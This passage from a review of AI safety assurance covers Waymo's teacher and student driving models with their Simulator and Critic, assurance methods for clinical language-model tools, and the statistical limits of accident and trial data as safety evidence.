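The full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. This is one way to address the delays in Talk2Drive, although Waymo gives no response times. Testing a teacher is not enough, because the student is a different model and may have lost some of the teacher's abilities.

Waymo uses several safeguards with the student. A separate layer in the car checks each path the generative model proposes. A Simulator creates difficult situations for training and testing, and a Critic looks for poor driving in simulated and real trips. When the Critic finds a problem, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in the Simulator. Waymo says it puts a new version on the road only after using its safety framework to confirm that there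 is no unreasonable risk.

This process covers much of the later stages of AMLAS, including feedback from deployment to training. Waymo controls the fine-tuning, the vehicle and the monitoring, so it has fewer gaps in its evidence than a carmaker that rents a model. Waymo does not say whether it used AMLAS, UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800 for this model, or what evidence it has about Gemini's pretraining.

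The main weakness is that the driving software, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they may share its errors. If the model has learned incorrectly how a certain vehicle moves, the Simulator may reproduce the error and the Critic may approve the car's response to it. Waymo presents the shared model as an advantage, because improving it benefits all three. The checking layer may also not be fully independent, since the decoder that plans the path also supplies signals for validating it. A reviewer would want to know how often the layer rejects a path, and how it performs when the model's perception is wrong.

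### Clinical language models

No full safety case from 2025 or 2026 for a clinical language-model tool appears to be public, even though clinicians have had such tools for some time. Suppliers may hold unpublished ones. The closest match is Aftab's doctoral thesis at the University of York, which develops an assurance method for clinical conversational agents based on machine learning. The method starts with a list of failure modes and a hazard analysis, derives requirements for the system, the model and its data, and assembles the results in GSN. Aftab's case studies and interviews suggest that the method improves traceability and helps identify failures that depend on context.

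Other researchers have built parts of an assurance case. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues wrote an ethics argument for AI voice agents in healthcare, using the pattern that later became the ethics module of BIG. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) drew two general GSN arguments about attacks on language models, one for text tasks and one for code, but applied neither to a measured system. They expect the code argument to be easier to support because software tests can measure whether translated code still works, while text has no equivalent test.

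Hazard and risk analysis have transferred to clinical models in at least two projects. *MATRIX* (2025) uses structured safety engineering to list clinical situations, the behaviour expected in each and the ways a conversation can fail. A second language model then checks test dialogues for those failures. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* keeps the existing risk-analysis structure for medical devices and uses simulation to estimate how a language model's errors could lead to harm. These estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions, which the method makes visible to a regulator.

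A model that judges another model also needs assurance. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for safety-critical text tasks such as triaging patients after surgery. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a classification of errors in summaries of consultations. Both papers provide methods for collecting evidence that a safety case could cite.

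One recent result affects how an integrator should collect that evidence. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Clinicians had marked which wrong answers were high-risk or unsafe, and had prepared both clean and conflicting evidence for the models to read. Better accuracy did not reliably bring better safety, and deployment conditions, such as the evidence a model received and how it retrieved documents, explained more of the variation in every safety measure than model family did.

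Multiple-choice questions are very different from clinical work, but the result supports the older frameworks' requirement to test the installed system. A hospital that chose the most accurate model and then changed its document search could lose more safety than it had gained by choosing that model.

Hospitals are using language tools before this work is complete. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) describes its investigation into tools that listen to consultations and write clinical notes. HSSIB announced the investigation on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026).

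### Shared methods and accident rates

The four systems with the most detailed accounts differ in what they kept and added:

| System | What carried over | What the team added | Main missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk2Drive | GSN, ISO 21448 on latency, ISO/PAS 8800 on value alignment | Refusals and actions on bad transcriptions as failure modes | A working safety monitor and tests in a vehicle |
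| SimLingo | HARA and GSN | Safe events and patterns for handling instructions | Measured error rates and evidence from real roads |
| Tender reviewer | Claims, arguments and evidence | A reusable pattern for comparing the AI with human reviewers | Results on real bids, and figures for fairness |
| Waymo | Testing, monitoring and a separate check on outputs | Teacher and student models, with a Simulator and Critic based on the same model | A published argument and details of the checking layer |

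All three published arguments use the familiar structure of claims and evidence, and the two about driving are also organized around hazards. None of the four accounts traces a hazard to pretraining data. Each team compensated by testing outputs or adding protections. This is encouraging for bounded uses, but three of the four systems were research projects or pilots, and the teams chose systems that suited their methods.

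Only Waymo reports an accident record for its system. It claims well over 100 million fully autonomous miles and more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries, compared with human drivers. Its article does not explain which roads, weather and human drivers Waymo used for the comparison, so readers cannot judge from it whether the comparison is fair.

The record also covers the whole service, including sensors, mapping and the choice of streets, and the software changed during that period. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the foundation model or from the safety process. Even this distance is short for measuring rarer events. The death rate on American roads is roughly one per 100 million miles, and by the earlier rule, 100 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below about three per 100 million. A new software version with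 10 million miles of its own and no deaths could be shown only to have a rate below about 30 per 100 million.

In medicine, a language-model tool in Kenya has been through a randomised trial. Before the trial, reviewers examined its advice in 16 primary-care clinics. *From model failure to system harm* recounts that they found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and that 67 of these reached the final notes. The tool also fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters (8.0%). The original study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), reports that clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial advice at different rates, and calls for local guardrails and trials with patients.

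The later trial followed 9,691 patients and found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. The high rate of harmful advice therefore did not detectably increase treatment failure, perhaps because clinicians corrected some of it and good advice offset the rest. But this does not prove that the outcomes were equal. Even if all 9,691 patients had been independent cases treated with the tool, finding no serious events related to it would only show that their rate was below about 1 in 3,200.

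The trial tested the tool, not a method of assurance. To find out whether a safety case prevents accidents, researchers would have to compare similar systems developed with and without one, and follow them long enough to count the harms. None of these studies makes that comparison.
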